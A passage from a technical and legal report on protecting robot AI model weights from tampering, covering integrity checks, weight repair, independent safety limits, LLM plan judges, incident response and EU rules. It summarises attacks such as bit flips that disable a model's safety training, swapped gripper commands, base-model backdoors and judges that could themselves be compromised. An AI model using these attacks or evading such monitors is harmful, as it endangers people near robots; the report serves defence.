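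The researchers tried 500,000 random single-bit flips on each of ten language models. With a fixed input of 200 tokens, the test caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of them, depending on the model. The highest rate was for Phi 4 mini, an INT8 model. With a one-token input, the test caught only 34.8% for that model, because a short input leaves the effects of many weights too small to detect. Most of the flips that the test missed were in the least significant bits and made no meaningful difference to text quality. The test also caught every example of two attacks that use 5 to 25 chosen flips to disable a language model's safety training.

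The test added between 1% and 7.7% to the running time on an A100 server, measured against generating an answer of up to 200 tokens. A robot's model does less work per decision, so the test would add a larger percentage to its running time. π₀.₅ takes about 49 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions on a Jetson Thor, and a test on a recorded image would take about as long. If the robot needs a new chunk every half second, one test per chunk would use about 10% of the GPU's time. For a flow-matching model, the test also has to fix the starting noise, and the owner should first confirm that an unaltered model gives exactly the same numbers every time.

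Backdoors are harder to detect because the recorded image wouldn't contain the trigger. An exact comparison might still reveal a tiny difference, but Tahmasivand and colleagues didn't test this type of attack. Hashing the weights avoids this uncertainty because it doesn't depend on the model's input.

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, propose a circuit that monitors the model during normal operation. It collects statistics from each layer, such as the proportion of zeros, and a small classifier decides whether they look normal. Its accuracy was up to 98% on image models and between 74% and 95% on language models, and it made each calculation about 10% slower. False alarms could be a serious problem for a robot. If only 1% of normal decisions set off the alarm, a robot making ten decisions a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The overhead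 is also an estimate from a circuit design, since no robot computer contains the circuit.

### Repairing the weights

If the weights in memory fail a check, an owner who keeps a verified copy on the robot can reload them from it. Reloading takes several seconds, during which the robot has no usable model, so it needs a safe way to wait.

Hashing small blocks separately can shorten the repair by identifying the damaged block. If the weights have the same layout in memory as in the file, the program can replace just those 4,096 bytes. LM-Fix is a more elaborate method for computers that would otherwise have to download a new copy. It stores extra reference numbers, equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size, and uses them to locate the damaged weights and calculate their original values. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer and was more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.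 *BitFlipScope* (2025) tries to repair a language model without a clean copy to compare it with. A robot with a verified copy on its own disk has little need for either method.

In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) repair weights as the processor reads them. They first flip bits in each layer to find which layers are fragile. For those layers, they compute correction bits that protect the most significant bits of each weight, then hide the correction bits in the least significant bits of sturdier layers. A secret key determines which weights are grouped together for correction, so an attacker can't easily aim more flips at one group than the correction bits can repair. The method needs no extra memory, and models stayed within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy even when 12% of the exposed bits were wrong.

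That last figure assumes that errors hit only the protected layers and leave the hidden correction bits intact, but Rowhammer flips and chance faults wouldn't be confined to those layers. The method can protect at most about 48% of a model, because the correction bits have to fit in the other layers. Checking at full speed needs a new circuit, which the team has designed but isn't available on a Jetson. Because hiding the correction bits changes the weights slightly, the owner would have to test and sign the changed version.

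Whichever method the owner uses, the software should record which block changed, when, and how before it repairs anything. A single bit flip that never recurs was probably a chance fault. If the same block keeps changing after each reload, the memory chip may be failing or a hostile program may still be running, and another reload won't fix either problem.

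## Limiting the harm from altered weights

An integrity check may detect a change only after the robot has acted on it, and no hash comparison can detect a backdoor in a file the owner has approved. Operators therefore have to plan for altered weights controlling a robot for a while. During that time, a safety controller that works separately from the learned model should keep the robot within the speed, force and reach its owner allows, and should be able to stop it.

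### Limits that don't use the model

Universal Robots' arms are a well-documented example. According to the company's *Configurable Safety Functions*, the owner can limit the position and speed of each joint and the angle of the tool, and can define planes in space that the tool, or the tool and the elbow, may not cross. The company's *Safety Functions Table* also lists a factory limit on each joint's torque, or turning force, which the owner can't change. The arm slows down or stops before it exceeds a speed limit. If a joint exceeds its torque limit, the system cuts the power.

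Suppose altered weights produce a command that would swing the arm into an aisle where people walk. The safety system compares the arm's position with the plane at the edge of the aisle and stops the arm there, whatever caused the command.

The limits have to suit the workplace. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, from the manual for the UR15 arm, warns that people can be exposed to hazards if the settings differ from those the owner's risk assessment calls for. An intruder who can edit the settings can therefore remove the protection without changing the safety software.

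### Keeping the safety controller independent

A safety controller protects against altered weights only if whoever altered them can't alter the controller too. This requires four kinds of separation from the model:

- **Processor.** A crashed or overloaded model must not delay a stop.
- **Memory.** A program that can overwrite the weights, or flip bits in them, must not be able to reach the limits.
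- **Software.** A flaw in the model's software must not also give access to the controller.
- **Update path.** The password or key that delivers new weights must not also deliver new speed limits.

Texas Instruments (2022) describes the traditional design as having two safety controllers beside the main processor, each with its own data, clock and power connections. If one fails, the other can still stop the robot. The company, which sells such chips, also describes a trend towards building safety functions into the main processor to save space and money. NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, launched in June 2026, combines AI computing and safety in a single platform, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Full-stack safety system for physical AI* (2026). A shared platform may be well partitioned, but a buyer should ask whether an administrator on the AI side can change the safety side's memory,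 settings or updates.

The owner can also test whether the limits work independently of the model. With nobody near the robot, a technician replaces the model with a simple program that commands movements slightly beyond each limit, then switches off the model's computer while the robot is moving. The limits should hold in both cases.

### Harm within the limits

Gao and colleagues used three bit flips to swap gripper commands, which could make an arm drop its load. Limits on the arm's movement would not prevent this. Universal Robots states in the manual for its UR5e arm that the safety system does not protect the gripper or other tool, or monitor whether it works.

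The owner can close part of this gap by adding a rule outside the model, such as allowing the gripper to open only when the load is just above a table or bin. That would stop the robot from dropping a load in mid-air, but not from carefully placing a bottle of bleach among the soft drinks. No limit on speed, force or position would block the bleach without also blocking a soft drink bottle of the same size and weight. The knife attack in the MuTRAP demonstration could also have stayed within such limits, since a knife can injure someone at low speed.

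### Checking the plan with another model

To catch a wrong object or a harmful purpose, a check must take account of what the robot is trying to do. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge the robot's plan. It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. It then gives the judge one step of the plan at a time, with the earlier steps and the current state of the remaining objects. If the judge labels the step malicious, the robot halts. Otherwise, PROTEA uses a separate request to a language model to work out how the step would change the room, then moves on to the next step.

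This record of earlier steps matters because a combination of steps can cause harm that no single step would. For example, throwing away a box is harmless unless the robot put someone's medicine in it five steps earlier.

Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on 750 ordinary household plans, some of which they had altered to include harmful behaviour, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave and switching it on. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan and the full room description at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

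| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

With these three judges, PROTEA caught at most slightly more harmful plans than the simpler method and raised more false alarms. Checking one step at a time led the judges to flag harmless steps, such as a robot approaching a bin. PROTEA was more useful with three weaker judges. When given whole plans, Phi-4 caught only 50.7% of the harmful ones and Mixtral-8x22B caught 53.2%. Both caught substantially more when they checked step by step. An owner should therefore test both methods with the judge they intend to use.

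Speed is another constraint. On a sample of 18 plans, PROTEA took an average of 25 to 204 seconds per plan, depending on the judge. That may be acceptable before a robot starts to tidy a kitchen, but it is far too slow for checking individual movements. PROTEA also can't help if the plan is sound and the altered weights are in the model that carries it out. If the plan is to put a cup on the table, for example, PROTEA can't detect that the gripper will open halfway there.

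Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy, but it is also a model, and an intruder who can alter the planner's weights may be able to alter the judge's. If both are built on the same base model, one backdoor could affect both. The judge therefore needs its own signed file and integrity checks, and should preferably use a different base model and run on a separate computer. The same applies to any neural network that slows a robot down when people are near. If someone alters its weights so that it no longer recognises people, the robot will stop slowing down for them without any visible fault.

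### Safe states for an arm, a humanoid and a drone

A safe state is one in which the robot can wait without endangering anyone. For many machines that means having no power, but some robots need power to stay safe.

| Robot | If the power goes off | Safer state | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | The brakes hold the arm, but the gripper may let go | Stopped, with the load secured or set down | Brakes and grip |
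| Walking humanoid | It falls | Standing still and balanced | Balance program, sensors, motors, battery |
| Drone | It falls | On the ground, away from people | Flight controller, sensors, motors, battery |

The fixed arm is the easiest case, though Universal Robots warns of hazards when a gripper loses power. A gripper that stays closed without power avoids dropping the load but may trap someone's fingers.

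Engineers at Siemens tested a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*). The open side has a light curtain, and a certified safety controller outside the robot sends stop commands by radio. When the robot receives a stop command or loses the radio link, it keeps its motors powered and comes to a balanced stand. The engineers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot stood still within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. Twelve successes are encouraging but compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

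A humanoid can't always freeze on the spot. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can itself cause a fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds. At the walking speed used in the safety standard for placing light curtains, a person would cover

1.6 m/s × 1.1 s = 1.76 m

in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the work area.

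The external controller in this set-up is independent of the robot, but it relies on an ordinary computer inside the G1 to receive the stop command and on the robot's own balance program to carry it out. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that the complete system meets a certified safety level.

Agility Robotics ran into a related problem with its humanoid, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version with an external safety controller, in which a communication fault made the robot fall. The company has since put a safety controller on board. In an emergency stop, the motors now keep their power until Digit can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

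Many drones have a separate flight controller that keeps them level, so they can hover or land after the software has stopped using the learned model. But a drone can hover only until its battery runs down, and landing straight down would be a bad choice over a road or a crowd. The operator therefore has to choose landing places before the flight and keep enough battery in reserve to reach one.

### What to do after a failed check

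The robot should first reach a safe state that its owner has chosen in advance for the work it is doing. An arm with an empty gripper can stop where it is, while an arm holding a hot pan may need to set it down. The robot should reach the safe state using a movement programmed beforehand, because the model's weights may have been altered.

The software must stop using the model at the same moment, along with any actions the model has already computed. A robot running π₀ carries out half a second of movement from each action chunk, so the software must discard the rest of the current chunk and refuse new ones.

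The next step is to preserve evidence. Reloading the model overwrites the altered weights, and switching off the computer erases them from memory, so the software should first copy the changed blocks to a different machine. Copying the whole model, if necessary, may take ten seconds or more. Cutting power only to the motors, where that is safe, leaves time for the copy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that logs identify the model version, the hardware, the task, the proposed and executed actions, and the timing. The owner may also need these records for a legal report.

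Only then should the owner restore a verified copy, after checking its signature and version. The robot should pass a short test before it returns to work, and a person should authorise the restart. If the cause is still unknown, keeping the robot out of service is safer than letting it fail and reload repeatedly.

Operators should decide whether to stop other robots that use the same file without waiting for the affected robot to be repaired. Suppose one of the warehouse's twenty arms finds a changed block in memory, while its file on disk still matches the approved hash. The other nineteen can hash their loaded weights in a few seconds and keep working if they match. If several arms have the same change, or the file in the shared storage account has changed, the warehouse should halt all twenty until it has checked each one from a clean computer. It should do the same if the intruder had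 a password that works on the other arms, because their own checks may no longer be reliable. If the approved file contains a backdoor, every arm that uses it has to stop, even though all the hashes match.

### False alarms and deliberate stops

A hash mismatch almost always means something has changed, though the change may be harmless, such as a random bit flip in an INT8 model. The owner can't tell at once whether a flip was random, so stopping the robot is sensible. An arm with a verified copy of the weights on its own disk may be running again in less than a minute.

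Alarms from a judge such as PROTEA are much less reliable. If half the plans in Altaweel and colleagues' test had been harmful, the figures for PROTEA with GPT-OSS-120B would imply a false alarm on about 28% of harmless plans:

0.856 × (1 − 0.754) / 0.754 ≈ 0.28

A robot that makes 50 harmless plans a day would then stop needlessly 14 times. Showing the same judge whole plans would reduce that to one or two. People who have to restart a robot 14 times a day will probably try to switch the judge off. It would be better for the robot to pause and ask a person about a suspicious plan, and to reserve the full incident response for a failed integrity check.

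Attackers can also cause stops, by corrupting a byte of the weights or by reaching through a light curtain. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), sponsored by the security company VicOne, describes FreezeVLA, an attack in which a single image makes a robot stop responding to instructions. A rule that halts the whole fleet after any failed check would make such attacks far more powerful, because changing one byte on one arm would stop all twenty. Having the other arms check themselves first avoids this in most cases.

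Quick recovery also makes these attacks less worthwhile. But an attacker who can corrupt the weights again after every reload can still keep the robot out of service. Loosening the check would let the robot run on weights the attacker controls, so the owner has to find out how the attacker is getting in. In the meantime, a spare robot or a person may need to do the work.

### Whether limits or integrity checks matter more

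Independent limits arguably come first because they cover every cause of bad behaviour. Altered weights are only one cause, and probably not the most common. A speed limit also applies when a model with authentic weights makes a mistake or an intruder commands the motors directly, while a hash check helps in neither case. The limit also helps protect a person standing beside the arm during the seconds before a hash check finds a change.

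The opposing argument is that limits are too coarse to replace integrity checks. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that traditional robot safety doesn't address the weaknesses that language models introduce. The inverted gripper and the misplaced bleach are failures of this kind. Limits also don't reveal that the weights have been altered. A robot could damage goods for weeks without crossing a limit, and the same altered file could be running on every robot in the fleet.

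Limits on speed, force and workspace are more useful when the main danger is the robot's movement. For an arm that stacks cardboard boxes near people, they prevent most serious injuries, and the owner should have them working before worrying about bit flips. They do much less for a robot that hands out medicine, because its worst mistakes involve slow, gentle movements. Hashing the weights at start-up takes only seconds, so there is little reason to omit it in either case.

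Relying on limits is harder to justify for humanoids, because cutting a humanoid's power doesn't put it in a safe state. Its safety controller can command a stop, but the balance program has to carry it out, so the owner also has to protect the integrity of that program and any weights it uses.

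## What laws and safety standards require

Two European Union product laws, one on machinery and one on cybersecurity, require companies that sell robots there to protect the robots' software and data from tampering. After a change in July 2026, the AI Act will apply to most robots only indirectly. None of these laws expressly requires anyone to check a model's weights, so how far they cover weights depends largely on whether weights count as software, data or neither.

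### Which rules apply from when

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive in January 2027. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. The EU's "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the AI Act's dates for high-risk systems and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

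| Date | What starts to apply | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | CRA duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | No |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including protection against corruption | No |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses, such as running water or electricity supplies | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining CRA duties | No |
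| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Yes, from 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | Yes, the Omnibus added them |

As of October 2026, the reporting duty is therefore the only one of these that a robot maker has to meet. It covers products already on the market as well as new ones. The other CRA duties apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. EU product law normally treats each unit separately, so selling the first robot of a series before that date doesn't exempt units sold after it.

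The Machinery Regulation excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, machines for military or police purposes, and many household appliances. A home robot may therefore fall under different safety rules from a warehouse arm that runs the same model.

### When weights are critical for a machine's safety

Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker must identify the software and data critical to meeting its health and safety requirements, and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". That wording would cover both chance bit flips and deliberate attacks. The robot must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. Connecting another device to the robot must not create a hazard, which is awkward for a robot with an open service port like the Go2's.

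Weights are clearly data, but it is harder to say whether they are critical to meeting the safety requirements. If a separate safety controller limits a robot arm's speed and force and keeps it inside its work area whatever the model outputs, the maker can argue that the arm meets those requirements with any weights. Stronger independent limits therefore weaken the legal case for protecting the weights.

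The argument has a gap, because the Regulation also requires particular attention to preventing objects held by a machine from falling. Limits on the arm's movement wouldn't prevent a fall if altered weights swapped the gripper's commands, as in Gao and colleagues' test. Unless something outside the model controls when the gripper may open, the weights look critical. Machines that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, and whose behaviour or logic is fully or partly "self-evolving", must also stay within their defined task and movement space. Speed and position limits help only to keep them within the movement space.

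The Regulation also requires that a machine's "parameters" must not change in an uncontrolled way if this could cause a hazard. Machine-learning engineers call weights parameters, but the requirement was presumably written for settings such as speed and pressure, since it was already in the 2006 directive, long before robots ran on large neural networks. A court might read it more broadly, but it would be a mistake for a maker to rest the case on it when better arguments are available.

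The maker also has to design the control system so that neither reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts nor a hardware fault leads to a hazard. What counts as foreseeable is a matter of judgment. An attack using a factory password that anyone can look up is surely foreseeable. A Rowhammer attack probably isn't if the computer has an untested type of memory and runs no untrusted programs, but the maker should write down why.

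European Union law requires an outside body to assess some machines before sale, including those in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the robot. A robot that uses machine learning only to pick up boxes wouldn't need the assessment on that ground. The law doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a safety model whose weights stay fixed after training.

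### Integrity and reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Of the two laws, the CRA is clearer on weights. *Annex I — Essential cybersecurity requirements*, an unofficial online summary, describes a duty to protect data and product functions against unauthorised manipulation. The official list is longer, covering stored, transmitted and otherwise processed data, commands, programs and configuration, and it requires the product to report corruption.

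This requirement covers weights whether or not they are software. A weights file is stored data, a download is transmitted data, and weights in working memory are data the robot is processing. The requirement applies on the basis of the maker's risk assessment, so the maker still decides how much protection is appropriate. People could therefore disagree about whether a hash check at start-up is enough for a robot that then runs for a week.

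The same annex forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities and requires a secure default configuration, as Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) sets out. A robot shipped with the unfixed LeRobot flaw in a reachable policy server would have trouble meeting the first requirement, and one with a factory login that can't be changed would have trouble meeting the second.

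Makers also have to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free software that nobody sells. This duty seems to cover a model from a public hub, although the CRA defines a component as software or hardware, and software as computer code, and weights alone are not obviously code. Relying on that distinction would be a considerable risk, since the general risk assessment has to cover the whole robot anyway.

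The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect the integrity of "sensitive or important data or functions". Tampering with the weights on a customer's robot would very likely count as severe, but a chance bit flip that ECC repaired would not, because the protection worked.

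If the maker learns of such an intrusion at 9:00 on a Monday, the early warning is due by 9:00 on Tuesday. The investigation may hardly have begun by then, but the warning mainly has to state whether the maker suspects a malicious act and where in the EU the product is on sale. The fuller notice is due by 9:00 on Thursday, and a final report is due within a month after that notice. If the intruder exploited a vulnerability in the robot, a final report on the vulnerability is also due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available.

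A maker that fails to meet these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Micro and small enterprises don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The warehouse that owns the robot has no duty to report under the CRA, though some operators have one under NIS 2, a separate EU cybersecurity law. The warehouse should still tell the maker about any problem promptly, because the maker can't report or fix a problem it doesn't know about.

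### What remains of Article 15 of the AI Act

Of the three laws, the AI Act comes closest to addressing bad weights directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and "model poisoning", the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. The second term fairly describes INFUSE, the backdoor attack on base models.

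But Article 15 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a different list in the AI Act, and only the classification rule and a few general provisions apply to products on that list. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, the move excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations.

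The European Union's Omnibus obliges the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, reflecting those in the AI Act, and to have them apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover cybersecurity, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A maker designing a robot now can reasonably treat Article 15 as a preview of the cybersecurity requirements. Article 15 will apply directly to a surgical robot if its AI is high-risk, because medical devices stayed on the original list.

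Many warehouse robots may not contain high-risk AI at all. In machinery, AI is high-risk when it is a safety component or the machine itself, and the law also requires an outside assessment. According to the Omnibus, a system meant only to automate work or improve performance doesn't perform a safety function. But its definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe a model that controls a heavy arm. Most such robots may still fall outside the high-risk category because they don't require an outside assessment, but this wouldn't exclude those whose learned model also performs a safety function.

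### Testing the claim that no rule requires verification

As VicOne notes, neither the CRA nor the AI Act explicitly requires robot makers to verify model weights, for example by hashing or signing the weights file or comparing it with an approved copy. The Machinery Regulation, which VicOne doesn't mention, doesn't explicitly require this either.

However, EU product laws usually set a goal and leave the method to the maker, so the absence of the word "hash" means little. The CRA requires protection of stored data against unauthorised change and a report when corruption occurs, and a robot would probably need some way of checking its weights to report that they were corrupted. VicOne itself advises companies to include model integrity in their compliance assessments, and warns that leaving it out may be hard to defend after an injury. VicOne sells security products, but the legal texts support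 its advice on this point.

The wording of the requirements leaves doubt about whether weights are a "component", when they are critical for safety, and how much protection in working memory is adequate. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the CRA in July 2026. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the guidance is not binding, but authorities will probably follow it. A maker should consult the guidance before deciding how to interpret the requirements, and should record the reasoning behind any decision to treat weights as outside a requirement.

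### What the standards add

Standards turn these goals into engineering requirements. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but a maker who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for a particular law, is presumed to comply with that law. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, reported in May that harmonised standards for the Machinery Regulation were still to come, and until then makers should base risk assessments on current technical standards.

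ISO 10218:2025 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for those who install robots in workplaces. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. Altered weights therefore matter if they could lead to a hazard, so the maker again has to consider which hazards the safety controller can contain. The United States has adopted the standard as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

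Part 3-3 of IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, requires a system to be able to detect, record, report and protect against unauthorised changes to software and to "information at rest". That term describes a weights file on disk well but weights in working memory poorly, so a system could meet the requirement and still miss a bit flip that happens an hour after the weights are loaded. Part 4-2, which applies to individual components, covers integrity checks on software, configuration and other information, and requires embedded devices to verify what they need for start-up before using it.

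IEC 62443 also defines four security levels, from protection against casual or accidental misuse (level 1) to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources (level 4). "Certified to IEC 62443" therefore means little by itself. A buyer should ask which part of the standard the certificate covers, at which level, and whether the assessment included the computer that runs the model.

Official advice from outside the EU is more direct. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries, recommends signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of AI files. The advice isn't binding or written for robots, but it makes it harder for a robot maker to argue that checking weights is an unusual precaution.

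### An evidence file for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company builds a robot arm for warehouses, downloads a VLA model from a public hub, fine-tunes it and starts selling the arm in the EU in January 2028. Both the Machinery Regulation and the CRA apply in full. The company is the manufacturer, and it is no less responsible for the arm because somebody else trained the base model and gave it away.

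| Evidence | What the company keeps | Duty it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who can change each copy of the weights, and whether the weights are critical for safety | CRA risk assessment; identifying critical software and data under the Machinery Regulation |
| Supplier record | The model's source, revision and hash, who made the training recordings, and the results of backdoor tests | CRA due diligence on third-party components |
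| Signed manifest | Hashes of every file the arm loads, with the company's signature and the conversion record | Protection against corruption under both laws |
| Boot and update records | Which version each arm loaded, failed checks, and who installed each update | Evidence of interventions under the Machinery Regulation; CRA duties on updates |
| Fault tests | Results with random bit flips in the exact file the arm runs | Showing that hardware faults don't cause hazards |
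| Safety-controller tests | Results with the model replaced, switched off or commanding movements beyond the limits, and with a load in the gripper | Showing that errors in control don't cause hazards or drop the load |
| Incident file | Time of discovery, changed blocks, affected arms and copies of each notice | CRA reports within 24 and 72 hours, and the final report |

The company has to keep the CRA documentation for at least ten years after sale, or for the whole support period if that is longer. The support period is normally at least five years, so if someone finds a backdoor in the base model in the fourth year, the company will almost certainly have to deal with it.

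The Machinery Regulation requires the log of safety software versions and related interventions to cover five years after each upload. If the company decides that the weights aren't safety software, it may be able to keep records of them for less time. However, logging the weights in the same way is simpler and takes up almost no space, since each update needs only one line with a version number and a hash.

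Some of this evidence could help an attacker. If specialists have found the bits that would disable the arm if changed, the file for the authorities can describe the method, the success rates and the changes the company made, while the list of bits is stored separately under tighter access controls. Authorities have to protect trade secrets and source code, but the company should still agree on secure handling before giving anyone that list.

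The warehouse that buys the arm needs a smaller file, mainly the maker's documents, the version on each arm and a record of any changes. If the warehouse fine-tunes the model itself, it may take on the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation. This happens only if the change wasn't foreseen by the maker, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and makes certain kinds of added protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Fine-tuning the arm to handle knives might meet these conditions, but fine-tuning it to handle a new shape of box rarely would.
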